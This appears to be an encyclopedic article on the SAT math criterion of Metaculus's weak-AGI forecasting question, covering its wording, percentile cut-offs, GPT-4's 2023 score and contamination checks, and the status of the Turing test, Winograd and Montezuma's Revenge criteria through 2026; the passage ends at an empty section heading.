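# The SAT math criterion in Metaculus's weak-AGI question

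## What the question asked in 2020

The SAT math criterion is one of four conditions in a question that opened in January 2020 on Metaculus, an online forecasting site. The question asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. To meet the criterion, a system must match the 75th percentile of human students on the math section of the SAT, an exam that many American colleges use in admissions, working only from images of the exam pages. That percentile is about 600 points out of 800. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 scored 700 in March 2023, but the question stayed open. A system can reach the required score without meeting the criterion as written, and meeting the criterion is not enough to resolve the question.

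### Metaculus and its date questions

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin were among the founders of Metaculus, a site where anyone can sign up and forecast. Users state probabilities directly, rather than buying and selling shares in an outcome as they would in a prediction market. The site combines these probabilities and scores each forecaster. According to Metaculus's *Less Noise, More Truth*, the scoring rewards people for reporting what they really believe.

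On a "when" question, a forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates by combining up to five weighted curves. If the range has an open end, they can also leave some probability beyond it. The range for the weak-AGI question (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) runs from March 2020 to 2200. In one snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), forecasters collectively put 1.5% of their probability after 2200. The headline figure is the community prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. The crowd thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by the median date, and the page also shows the quartiles on either side.

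Metaculus administrators must resolve questions according to the written criteria. The site compares those criteria to a legal contract and tries to follow the text wherever it can, because two careful readers who understand a question differently cannot both be scored fairly. Background remarks normally don't affect the resolution. So a forecaster who expects "weakly general AI" in the everyday sense next year, but doubts that any system will pass the listed tests by then, should give a later date.

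Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gives an opening date of 18 January 2020 and a closing date of 1 January 2200. It lists its author only as "Anthony", almost certainly Aguirre. In the background text, he pointed to wide disagreement among experts. In one survey, half of AI researchers gave even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth did not expect even odds until 2100 or later. He hoped Metaculus users could narrow the range.

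The question's original title implied a more capable system than the present one does. The web address of an older copy of Metaculus' question page contains the words "first artificial general intelligence system", and early quotations of the text define "an artificial general intelligence" where later ones define an "AI system". Forum readers objected in 2020 that the four tests fell well short of what most people mean by AGI. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 23 August of that year and included a complex manual task among its requirements. The word "weakly" in the earlier question's title now distinguishes it from the stricter one.

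### Four tests for one system

The fullest record of the earlier wording is a copy of the question that circulates as Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). It lists four criteria:

- The system must reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
- It must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to; the question names the WinoGrande problem set as one option.
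- It must reach the 75th percentile on a full SAT math section.
- It must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms on less than 100 hours' worth of play.

A single "unified" system has to do all four tasks. The author wanted it to be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress aloud during the game, but he did not mean this as an extra test of introspection. The rule excludes a bundle of specialist programs behind one interface, such as a game player, a chatbot and a geometry solver. It also means that one system's SAT score cannot be combined with another system's success at the Atari game.

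The preamble calls all four tasks "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". This understates the difficulty of the SAT task. By definition, most of the comparison group scores below the 75th percentile, and many graduates who have not used trigonometry for ten years would have to study first.

A direct demonstration can settle the question, and so can a "confident credible statement" from a system's developers that it would pass. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. The answer is the date on which the public first learned of the system and its capabilities, even if the system is not recognized as the first to qualify until years later.

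### The SAT clause, phrase by phrase

An earlier Metaculus question, *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT*, covered the same exam with a deadline of 2025. It drew 394 forecasters, and the community prediction was 70% after forecasting closed. People could easily disagree about what counts as "credibly well". The SAT clause in the weak-AGI question is much more precise, and most of its phrases rule out an easy way of passing.

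The criterion covers the *full* mathematics section. From 2016 until a digital exam replaced the paper one, that section had 58 questions: 20 without a calculator in 25 minutes, then 38 with one in 55 minutes. Forty-five were multiple choice and 13 required the student to supply a number. *Understanding SAT Scores* (2017), a guide from the College Board, which runs the exam, lists the content as algebra, problem solving and data analysis, the manipulation of complex equations, geometry and trigonometry. Requiring the full section meant that a developer could not leave out the questions with awkward diagrams and publish a result on the algebra alone.

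The *75th percentile* is well above what a student could expect from guessing. The raw score is the number of correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, so blind guessing among four options would earn about 11 of the 45 multiple-choice points. The College Board converts the raw score to a scaled score between 200 and 800, using a separate table for each version of the exam to account for small differences in difficulty. Only the scaled score has a percentile, which depends on the group of students the College Board uses for comparison.

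The author specified an exam of *circa 2015 to 2020*, which fixed the difficulty of the test despite any later changes to the SAT. The SAT underwent a major redesign during that period, however, and the word "circa" allows either version. The College Board had announced the redesign in March 2014, according to the Wikipedia article *SAT*, and students first sat the new version in March 2016. A 2015 paper is therefore from the old SAT, which had a different number of math questions and deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong multiple-choice answer.

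The system must also work from "just images of the exam pages", which makes reading the page part of the test. The leading language models of early 2020 took in only text, so anyone testing one would have had to type out the questions. That would have meant doing part of the work for the model, such as putting a fraction or an exponent into clean notation and describing a triangle or a scatterplot in words. Some SAT questions cannot be solved without their figure. It is less clear how this condition fits with the "unified" rule. A program that converts the page to text with a separate recognition tool and then passes the text to a language model does start from images, but a strict judge might call it cobbled together.

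The clause has no time limit and does not specify whether a system may use a calculator or write code on the no-calculator part, or how many attempts it gets.

### Whether 600 is the right number

The author added in brackets that the 75th percentile "was a score of 600 in 2016". The figure in the College Board's tables differs from this by no more than a few questions' worth of points.

PrepScholar, a test-preparation company, has compiled the math percentiles of test-takers from the College Board's annual guides. In 2016 a score of 600 was at the 73rd percentile, so a student needed 610, at the 76th, to reach the 75th. A 600 was at the 76th percentile in 2017 and at the 75th from 2018 to 2022. There is reason to trust the 2016 figure less than the later ones, because the new exam had only just begun and NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, treats the graduating class of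 2017 as the new baseline for comparing years.

The figure may come from the old SAT. The College Board's *SAT Percentile Ranks* (2013) puts a math score of 600 at the 75th percentile of that year's college-bound seniors. If the old exam's percentiles had changed little by 2016, "600 in 2016" would be correct for the version that most of the class of 2016 took.

The choice of comparison group makes a larger difference. The phrase "the corresponding year's human students" could mean the students who took the SAT or all students of that age. The College Board publishes percentiles for both groups. It bases the national percentiles on a research sample weighted to represent all US students in grades 11 and 12, including those who never take the SAT. Test-takers are generally better at math, so the same score ranks higher among all students. *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles*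 puts a math score of 600 at the 75th percentile of test-takers and the 81st of all students. A score of 580 is enough to reach the 75th percentile of all students.

| Comparison group | Percentile of a 600 in math | Lowest score at or above the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| College-bound seniors, 2013 (old SAT) | 75 | 600 |
| Test-takers, 2016 | 73 | 610 |
| Test-takers, 2017 | 76 | 600 |
| Test-takers, 2018 to 2022 | 75 | 600 |
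| All US students in grades 11 and 12 | 81 | 580 |

The definition of a percentile also changed. In 2013 it meant the share of students with a lower score, but in the newer guides it means the share with an equal or lower score. Under the old definition, the cut-off in the 2018 to 2022 tables would be one step higher, at 610, because the 75% of students who scored 600 or lower are the same students who scored below 610.

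The choice of percentile table moves the cut-off by at most 30 points, between 580 and 610. The College Board puts the margin of error on one student's section score at 30 points either way, so a student who scored 600 could score anywhere in that range on another day with no change in ability. The choice of table could determine whether an AI system near the cut-off passes, but it wouldn't affect one that scored 700, which was at least the 91st percentile of test-takers in every year from 2016 to 2022.

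### The training-data cap and its removal

The earlier wording also limited the system to "less than ten SAT exams as part of the training data". Other collections of mathematics problems were "fair game" if they were "arguably distinct from SAT exams". The current wording includes neither provision.

The limit was probably meant to stop a system from passing through familiarity with the test. SAT questions follow recurring patterns, and a system that had seen hundreds of past papers might recognise a problem, or even recall its answer, without being able to do much mathematics. Nine exams in the post-2016 format contain 522 questions, which is enough to learn what the test looks like but few to drill on. The permission made the rule reasonable, since nobody expected a machine to learn algebra from nothing.

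The cap did not fully guard against memorising, though. It limited the number of exams but did not say which ones, so a literal reader could accept a system whose nine training exams included the one it later sat. A worse problem was that outsiders could not check whether a system met the cap. Developers train large language models on enormous amounts of web text, where SAT papers and preparation material are common, and they rarely disclose exactly what they used. At least one forum commenter suggested using an exam published after the model's training data ends, which would prevent memorising. But the clause calls for an exam from about 2015 to 2020, and exams that old could be in the training data of a model from 2023 or later.

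Commenters arguing about Google's Gemini model, released in December 2023, still treated the cap as part of the question, as did a commenter in the debate over Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays on AI timelines, published in June 2024. Unless that last commenter was quoting an outdated copy, the cap was in force until at least the middle of 2024, more than a year after GPT-4's release. It was gone by December 2026, but the evidence doesn't show when in that interval it was removed.

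Metaculus does not appear to have explained the edit publicly. The most likely reason is that nobody could verify the condition, which would have made the question very hard to resolve. Still, the edit seems inconsistent with the site's policy, which warns that changing an open question can hurt some forecasters' scores and says that clarifications suit questions that have not been open long or that contain gaps or contradictions. This question had been open for more than four years, and the cap was clear, though impractical. Removing it made the clause easier to satisfy, which favours people who forecast an early date over those who had counted on the cap to delay resolution. Before the edit, a commenter in the Gemini discussion had said that losing a long forecast to such a change would be very upsetting. Community predictions from before and after the edit also refer to slightly different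 events.

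## How GPT-4 reached the score in 2023

### SAT math before large language models

Researchers had been building programs to solve SAT math problems for years before the Metaculus question opened, with modest results. One of the best known was GeoS, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. It attempted only multiple-choice questions on plane geometry that came with a diagram. According to *Solving Geometry Problems* (Seo, Hajishirzi et al., 2015), GeoS first turned the text of a question into candidate statements, such as "AC is perpendicular to BD", and scored each one for how well it fitted the wording. It then compared the statements with the diagram, kept the set that best fitted both the text and the diagram, and passed that set to a numerical solver. It gave an answer only if exactly one of the five options was consistent with that set.

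On 55 official SAT questions, GeoS got 27 right and 1 wrong, and left 27 blank. It scored 49% after the old exam's quarter-point penalty for a wrong answer. The University of Washington extrapolated this to about 500 out of 800 on the whole math section, the average for that year, in its press release *AI system solves SAT geometry questions as well as average human* (2015). The extrapolation was generous, because GeoS could not attempt the algebra that makes up most of the exam and did not read the labels in the diagrams, which the researchers supplied.

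Four years later, a contest covered the full range of questions. *SemEval 2019 Task 10* (Hopkins, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best entry answered 45% of 1,082 questions from SAT practice exams correctly, compared with 17% for random guessing. AiFu, the winning program, mainly used hand-written rules to translate English into formal logic. It got 71% of the algebra questions phrased in standard mathematical vocabulary, but only 25% of the word problems about everyday situations and 27% of the geometry questions. The organisers gave contestants more than 50 practice exams to train on. The Metaculus question, written seven months later, set a limit of fewer than ten.

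### The results of March 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists GPT-4's SAT math score as 700 when the model could see the figures and 690 when it could not. OpenAI put both scores at about the 89th percentile of test-takers, though the College Board's tables place a 700 slightly higher. GPT-3.5, the model then used in the free version of ChatGPT, scored 590, at about the 70th percentile. That score is just below the usual cut-off of 600 but above the 580 needed if the comparison group is all US students.

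OpenAI's exams were either the most recent official papers available to the public or practice exams from 2022–2023 study guides it had bought. It did not say which SAT paper it used. It ran each multiple-choice exam once, after adjusting its method on another exam of the same type.

Each prompt gave GPT-4 several solved questions in a similar format, with explanations, followed by the new question. GPT-4 wrote an explanation and then chose an answer. If a question had a figure, OpenAI put the image in the prompt next to the typed text. For the runs without vision, it replaced the figure with a text tag containing a meaningless filename. OpenAI calculated the scaled score with the conversion chart from an official sample SAT, which it found on PrepScholar's site.

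GPT-4 with vision answered 51 of the 58 questions correctly. OpenAI listed all 58 as multiple choice, although students had to supply a number for 13 questions on a paper SAT of that period, and it did not explain how it presented those 13. Adding answer options would have made them easier. But even with all 13 marked wrong, GPT-4 would have had 38 correct answers. The College Board's *Scoring Your SAT Practice Test #1* (2015) converts 51 correct answers to a score of 710, as OpenAI's chart did, and 38 to 600.

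### Had GPT-4 seen the questions before?

The obvious objection to the score was contamination, the presence of exam questions in GPT-4's training data.

OpenAI checked whether the exam questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data. It removed the spaces and symbols from both, took three random 50-character strings from each question, and flagged the question if any of them appeared in the training data. The search flagged 4 of the 58 math questions, or 7%. GPT-4 had answered all four correctly, along with 47 of the other 54. It scored 710 on all 58 questions, and projecting from the 54 unflagged ones gave 700. OpenAI published the lower figure. For the version without vision, the same adjustment lowered the score from 700 to 690.

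Four correct answers out of four is weak evidence of memorising, because a model that gets 87% of questions right would get all four right more than half the time. A question's presence in the training data also doesn't necessarily improve the model's score on it. On the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, GPT-4 did worse on the questions flagged as matches (64%) than on the others (84%).

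OpenAI acknowledged that the search could also miss a match if the exam differed slightly from the copy in the training data. The search would usually miss practice questions with the same structure but different numbers too, and these are common in preparation books. OpenAI did not search the much smaller set of data that it used to fine-tune the model after its main training.

Stronger evidence came from Kamilė Lukošiūtė's *Maybe don't give language models standardized tests* (2024). She tested GPT-4 on the October 2023 SAT, which came out after the model's training data ended, so GPT-4 could not have memorised it. On the 42 questions without a figure, it got 37 right, or 88%. That is about the same rate as on OpenAI's exam, which may have included harder questions with figures. Familiarity with the style of the SAT may well have helped GPT-4, as it helps students, but memorising particular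 questions cannot account for much of its score.

### OpenAI's test against the clause

GPT-4 cleared the required score by 100 points. It would also have passed under a different conversion chart, since 51 correct answers convert to between 710 and 750 on three official tables. OpenAI used a full 58-question math section, though the exam may have been newer than the question's date range of "circa 2015 to 2020".

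OpenAI did not test the page-image condition. GPT-4 received typed questions and saw images only of the figures, so it never had to find a question on a printed page or read an exponent in small type. However, the Metaculus question accepts a credible statement from a system's developers in place of a demonstration, and OpenAI stated that GPT-4 showed "similar capabilities" on documents with photographs, diagrams or screenshots as on plain text. In March 2023, a lenient judge could have read this as a claim that the model would also pass from page images. Lukošiūtė's results suggest that relying on that claim would have been a mistake.

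OpenAI disclosed too little for anyone to check whether GPT-4 met the training-data cap, which was still part of the question at the time. It said only that it had trained GPT-4 on public data, such as internet text, and on licensed data. It withheld the details, citing competition and safety. The contamination search doesn't show whether GPT-4 met the cap, because it looked for questions from one exam and did not count the SAT exams in the data.

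GPT-4 probably exceeded the cap. The organisers of the 2019 contest had digitised over 70 SAT practice exams and posted them on GitHub, a public site for code and data. If OpenAI's training data included one copy of that collection, it contained at least seven times the permitted number of exams. OpenAI also found that GPT-4's exam skills came mostly from its main training and very little from fine-tuning. The model answered 53 of the 58 math questions correctly before fine-tuning and 50 after it. The main training data therefore mattered most for the cap, and outsiders knew less about it than about the rest of the data.

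Two other features of OpenAI's procedure look like violations of the cap but are not:

- The solved questions in the prompt were not training data. Training changes the model permanently, whereas a prompt affects only the answer to that prompt. The cap applied to training alone.
- OpenAI had deliberately added problems from MATH and GSM-8K, two standard collections of mathematics problems, to the training data. The earlier wording permitted such collections.

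### GPT-4 on images of whole questions

In February 2024 Lukošiūtė published a test that came much closer to the page-image condition. About 30% of the math questions on the October 2023 exam had a graph or other figure, and she wanted to show how much a model's score depends on the way the tester presents them. She ran GPT-4 in four ways:

- With an image of each whole question, its accuracy was 0.690.
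- With typed questions and a text tag in place of each figure, as in OpenAI's runs without vision, it was 0.672.
- On only the questions without figures, it was 0.881.
- With typed questions and each figure written as drawing code, it was 0.845.

GPT-4 answered 40 of the exam's 58 questions correctly (0.690) when it could see the figures, and 39 (0.672) when it could not. When it was given the figures as code, it answered 49 correctly.

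Comparing the runs suggests where GPT-4 went wrong. If it got the same 37 questions without figures right every time, then it got 2 of the 16 questions with figures right when it had only a tag, 3 when it saw the images, and 12 when it had the code. Guessing among four options would get about 4 right. On this assumption, GPT-4 could do the mathematics behind most of the figures but got almost nothing from looking at them. It may also have understood a few more figures and lost the points by misreading printed text elsewhere. Lukošiūtė noted that GPT-4 was known to struggle with small text and with the exact position of things in an image. She compared it to a student with poor eyesight, for whom the College Board would provide a large-print exam.

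The result with code may overstate GPT-4's ability. One question asked for the equation of a line drawn through a scatterplot. The code for that line would give away the answer if the tester defined the line by its slope and intercept rather than by two points on it.

Whether 40 correct answers are enough depends on the exam's conversion table. The comparison below uses the official charts for three practice tests in the same format: #1, #3 (College Board, *Scoring Your SAT Practice Test #3*, 2015) and #4 (College Board, *Scoring Your SAT Practice Test #4*, 2016).

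| Conversion table | Figures replaced by a tag (39 correct) | Whole question as an image (40 correct) | Figures as code (49 correct) | Fewest correct answers for a 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Test #1 | 600 | 610 | 690 | 38 |
| Practice Test #3 | 640 | 650 | 710 | 34 |
| Practice Test #4 | 660 | 670 | 740 | 32 |

Given the questions as images, GPT-4 passed on all three tables, with two to eight questions to spare. The lowest of the three scores, 610, would also meet the stricter cut-off for 2016 test-takers. But on a 58-question test, chance alone can easily change the result by three or four correct answers, more than the margin on the first table. Lukošiūtė warned that the SAT has too few questions for precise measurement.

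GPT-4 also reached 600 on all three tables without seeing any figures. An SAT math section has enough text-only questions that a strong solver can pass on those with a little luck. So for a system at GPT-4's level, the page-image condition mostly tested whether it could read printed questions accurately. It did not need to understand diagrams, the task GeoS was built for.

Her test still differed from the clause's requirements in two ways. The exam was from 2023, and GPT-4 received the questions one at a time rather than as full pages. A strict judge could have rejected the result for either reason, but it is good evidence that a publicly available model could barely reach the required score from images in early 2024.

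### Later tests and the page-image condition

In *GPT takes the SAT*, Suresh and Rawat (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, math questions from every year between 2008 and 2023. They were more interested in the exam than the model, since better results from the same model on newer papers would presumably mean that the papers had become easier. They estimated that SAT math became 71 points easier over the period. If so, a system near the cut-off would have a better chance with a paper from the end of the clause's 2015–2020 window.

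Their method makes that figure uncertain. They typed out the questions and omitted any with graphics or large tables. The redesigned SAT puts more weight on graphs and data, so this may have removed more of the difficult material from the newer papers. They also assumed that the model's peculiarities cancel out between years, but that assumption would fail if the model had memorised more questions from some years than from others. Since GPT-4 Turbo saw no images, the study provides no evidence about the page-image condition.

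The other study, *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (Shahriar, Lund and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, on a practice test for the new digital SAT. GPT-4o answered 25 of 27 questions correctly in the first math module and 22 of 27 in the second, or 87% overall. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4, whose score they gave as 87.5%. But that figure is GPT-4's scaled score of 700 divided by 800, not the share of questions it answered correctly. That share was 88%, so the two models performed about equally well.

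An accuracy of 87% on a paper SAT would earn a score of at least 700. But Shahriar and colleagues did not specify whether they typed the questions or supplied them as images. One of the mistakes they reproduced involves a graph of a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 40 and the horizontal axis at 60. GPT-4o correctly identified the line as sloping downwards but picked the equation with the two numbers swapped. It seems to have had some access to the graph and to have misread it.

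These results make it hard to name the day a system first met the page-image condition. The earliest defensible date is 25 February 2024, when Lukošiūtė published her test, though someone who insisted on a comfortable margin or an older exam could reasonably have disagreed. By December 2026 the ability itself was beyond reasonable dispute, because leading models routinely accepted images of documents and solved mathematics far harder than anything on the SAT. The doubt probably disappeared during 2024 or 2025. GPT-4 was already good enough at mathematics to score about 700 on an unseen exam, and only needed to read images more accurately.

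## The tests that kept the question open, 2023 to 2026

After GPT-4's SAT score in March 2023, people who followed the weak-AGI question turned to its first criterion, a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". The SAT and Winograd criteria use fixed questions with known answers, and newer language models kept doing better on them. The Atari criterion seemed odd, but it also seemed that somebody would eventually make the effort to meet it. But the difficulty of a Turing test depends on the judges, and the question doesn't specify who they should be.

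### The Loebner contest

The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest founded by the American inventor Hugh Loebner. The most humanlike program each year won a bronze medal. No program ever won the silver medal, which was for passing as a person in a text conversation.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the 2018 format from archived web pages. The organisers chose the finalists with 20 set questions and no follow-ups. The final had four judges, four bots, four humans and four rounds. In each round, each judge exchanged instant messages with one bot and one human for 25 minutes, so every bot faced 100 minutes of questioning in total. A bot that fooled half the judges would win silver. Mitsuku won bronze that year but fell far short of the silver threshold.

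The last contest, in 2019, had no judges, and no official body can now award the medal. The words "of the type" allow an equivalent test, but someone has to decide what counts as equivalent.

Even a perfect imitation of a person could miss the silver medal. Judges would have to guess, so the bot would have a 50% chance of winning each round and an 11/16 (69%) chance of fooling at least two of the four judges. The Metaculus clause requires a system that passes "reliably". To win silver in 95% of contests, a bot would need to win about 75% of its rounds, so judges would have to pick it as the human more often than they picked the real person. The question's author probably meant only that one lucky contest is not enough.

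### How hard should the judges try?

The LessWrong post argues that the Loebner criterion is the hardest of the four because it alone is adversarial. Unlike an SAT paper, whose questions are fixed, a judge can find a weak point and keep pressing on it. One commenter suggested that judges play board games by text, since GPT-4 played them badly. According to the post, a fine-tuned GPT-4 could probably get through the 20 set questions of the selection round, but the final was far beyond it. In the author's experience, even an unpractised judge could usually spot a bot within two minutes, unless the human was pretending to be a bot.

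A bot also has to hide what it can do. Steve Worswick, who created Mitsuku, pointed out that a person asked for the population of Norway would not normally give the exact figure. Safety training causes a similar problem. In the 2024 debate over Aschenbrenner's essays, a commenter observed that any mainstream model would give itself away by lecturing a judge who asked how to make chemical weapons. A developer could presumably remove that habit, but the question requires an existing system that passes.

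Metaculus administrators concluded that the criterion means an adversarial test with "reasonably well informed judges", rather than people who know little or nothing about the field, because judges in past contests had asked the chatbots Winograd schema questions. This evidence is thin, since anyone can copy a Winograd question from the internet. Still, the administrators' interpretation is the nearest thing to an official reading, and an adversarial test fits the contest's history better than a casual chat with strangers does.

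Others thought the criterion was already within reach. In a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter quoted the administrators and doubted that current systems could pass. Another offered to bet that existing models, given less than $100,000 of further training, would do as well as the median human, and thought Metaculus might agree because the administrators' comment was by then quite old.

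### GPT-4.5 and the Turing test of 2025

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, published the best evidence for the optimistic view in March 2025. In an earlier study of theirs, judges talked to one partner at a time and took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes the new study's harder design, in which the judge chats with two hidden partners at once, a person and a machine, and then says which is the person. The Loebner final paired its contestants the same way.

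The judges were undergraduates and paid online workers. Each conversation lasted up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages. Some models received a "persona" prompt telling them to act like a shy young person who knew internet slang. The table gives the share of games in which judges picked each system as the human. The last column gives the calculated chance of fooling at least two of four judges at that rate.

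| System | Share of games won | Chance of a silver medal at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | 49% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 45% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 20% |

GPT-4.5 won far more often than expected by chance because of its prompt. The LessWrong post had predicted that a developer could fairly easily fix the problem of a bot knowing too much, perhaps with a prompt alone.

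The result for ELIZA suggests that these judges were much easier to fool than Loebner's. ELIZA mostly turns the user's statements back into questions. If Loebner judges had been as easy to fool, a final with four bots as good as ELIZA would have produced a silver medallist in most years, but the contest never had one.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticises the study, along with "Human or Not?", an online game in which over 1.5 million people tried to tell humans from AI models. It argues that such short exchanges cannot expose a model's problems with long-term coherence, context and abstract reasoning. It also calls this a very simple version of the test, on which even humans do not perform well. Part of this criticism concerns whether passing shows humanlike intelligence, which the Metaculus clause doesn't cover. The complaint about length is relevant to the clause,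 because a Loebner judge had 25 minutes.

Jones and Bergen have since narrowed that gap by adding a test of 15-minute conversations to their study, which appeared in *PNAS* in 2026. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, models passed as human at that length too, and Jones said it was "relatively easy" to prompt them to do so. A judge who hasn't identified the model after 15 minutes seems unlikely to do so in the remaining ten.

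The choice of judges matters more. Most judges in the 2025 study made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. Fewer tried to override the model's instructions or said something bizarre, though these methods worked better. The administrators interpret the question as requiring judges who know and use such methods, so GPT-4.5's pass doesn't count, even though the test used the right pairing. A more lenient reader could accept the result as equivalent to Loebner silver.

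### Two questions about the silver prize

Metaculus had two other questions about this test, and neither settles what the clause means.

Metaculus' question 73, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, is one of the site's earliest and drew 791 forecasters. By December 2024, several months before Jones and Bergen published their result for GPT-4.5, the question had closed to new forecasts and was awaiting resolution, with the community predicting a 60% chance of a pass.

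Question 8025 on Metaculus, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), opened two years after the last contest. It attracted only five forecasters, whose median was July 2031. The question had a closing date of 14 March 2025, and Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous, which leaves forecasters unscored. It depended on an award from a contest that no longer took place. The weak-AGI question does not have this problem because it asks only for a test of the same type, so the ruling is a poor guide to how Metaculus would treat an independent Turing test.

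### Was the Turing test the only obstacle?

In March 2023 it was not. GPT-4 fell short of the Winograd criterion as well, though not by much.

A typical Winograd schema is "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". A reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases to see that "it" is the trophy. WinoGrande has about 44,000 problems of this kind. Its creators filtered out many that a program could solve by noticing which words tend to occur together. Humans get 94% right, and guessing gets 50%. OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4, below the 90% that the question requires.

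Unicorn, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, appears to have been the first to pass 90%, scoring about 91% in 2021. But its developers had trained it specifically on common-sense questions, and it was not suited to taking the SAT or playing an Atari game. Among general-purpose language models, Google's PaLM 2 reached 90.9% in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release. Anthropic reported a lower score, 88.5%, for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. By December 2026, models were proving famous open conjectures in mathematics, and the pronoun test was no longer a plausible reason for the question to remain open.

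### All 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*

The Atari criterion has remained unmet for much longer. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game from 1984, the player explores a pyramid full of traps, keys and locked doors. The game has three levels of 24 rooms each, so "all 24 rooms" means every room of one level.

The game is hard for a program that learns by trial and error because it gives few rewards along the way. To leave the first room, a player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open a door. Random button-pressing almost never gets that far. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) describes one remedy, a bonus for reaching situations the program has rarely encountered. After 50 million frames, the program with the bonus had reached 15 rooms, compared with two for the program without it.

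At 60 frames a second, the clause's limit of 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. The 2016 program had therefore used more than twice the limit to reach 15 rooms. In 2018 an OpenAI program sometimes found all 24 rooms, but it trained on nearly two billion frames, more than a year of continuous play. So finding all the rooms within the limit was still unsolved when the Metaculus question opened.

*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a more efficient method. The program saves promising positions and resets the game to one of them to explore from there, so it doesn't have to survive the same traps again. A human with a joystick can't do this, and the clause specifies "standard controls", so a strict judge might reject the method. Resetting also reduces play time, and *Go-Explore* separately reports how many frames the program would have needed if it had replayed its way back to each position.

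Even with this advantage, such programs usually take too long. *TopoExplore* (2026) compares Go-Explore with a variant that gives priority to unexplored rooms it has already surrounded. Go-Explore reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of runs, and those runs took a median of 42 million frames, or about 194 hours of play. The variant reached it in 60% of runs, with a median of 43 million frames, or about 199 hours. Because these are medians, an unusually quick run might finish within 100 hours. Unlike the Turing test clause, this one doesn't require reliability, so one such run could arguably be enough if the judge also accepted the resets.

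A report that a program has "beaten" the first level also doesn't show that it visited all 24 rooms. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains that a player can reach the second level after visiting only 15 of them, with three of the four keys. A program that plays for points or progress gains little from visiting the other nine.

All these programs are specialists that could not attempt an SAT question or pass a Turing test, so they fail the "unified" rule. General-purpose models may have read walkthroughs of *Montezuma's Revenge*, which the clause doesn't forbid, but their problem is turning that knowledge into well-timed jumps. A blogger who tried video games with Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a computer by looking at the screen, found that it struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours. The post, *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video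 Games*, names the Atari requirement as the one keeping the Metaculus question open.

The agents of late 2026 are far more capable and might get around this by writing and training their own game-playing program. It is unclear whether that would count, because one could say either that the agent learned the game using a tool it built, or that the program did the learning and the agent only created it.

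### Mollick's tally and the position in December 2026

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, also said in February 2026 that only the Atari game remained. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he wrote on X that GPT-4.5 had passed a test equivalent to the Loebner Prize, GPT-3 had met the Winograd criterion, and GPT-4 had met the SAT criterion. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that he repeated the tally in March, citing a post by Stefan Schubert.

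Mollick was right that the Atari game test had not yet been passed, but he was too generous in counting the other three as passed. GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original Winograd schemas but only 78% on WinoGrande, the harder set that the question names. OpenAI's SAT test of GPT-4 used typed questions instead of page images. GPT-4.5 fooled students and online workers rather than well-informed judges. The tally also credits three different models, so it could not resolve the question even if every entry were correct.

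| Criterion | Best evidence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loebner-type Turing test | GPT-4.5 beat humans in 73% of five-minute games; models also passed at 15 minutes | Disputed; not shown with well-informed judges |
| 90% on a robust Winograd test | PaLM 2 scored 90.9% on WinoGrande in 2023 | Met |
| SAT math from page images | GPT-4 narrowly passed on images of single questions in 2024 | Ability no longer in doubt |
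| *Montezuma's Revenge*, 24 rooms in 100 hours | Specialist programs typically need almost 200 hours | Not shown by any general-purpose system |

No developer appears to have shown that a single system meets all four criteria. Metaculus still listed the question as open in the second half of 2026, after 682 comments, and does not appear to have ruled on any individual criterion.

A developer could still settle the question with a credible statement instead of a demonstration. OpenAI came close to making a broader claim when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra fitted the definition. His remark doesn't settle the question, because a qualifying statement would have to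 cover all four tests, including the one on a 1984 Atari game.

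## How the forecast moved, 2020 to 2026

The question's median forecast fell from the 2040s to the mid-2020s between spring 2022 and spring 2023. It then moved gradually later, reaching June 2028 by summer 2026, before returning to September 2027 that October. GPT-4's SAT score was published near the end of the 2022–23 drop, so it can explain only a small part of it.

### The community prediction by date

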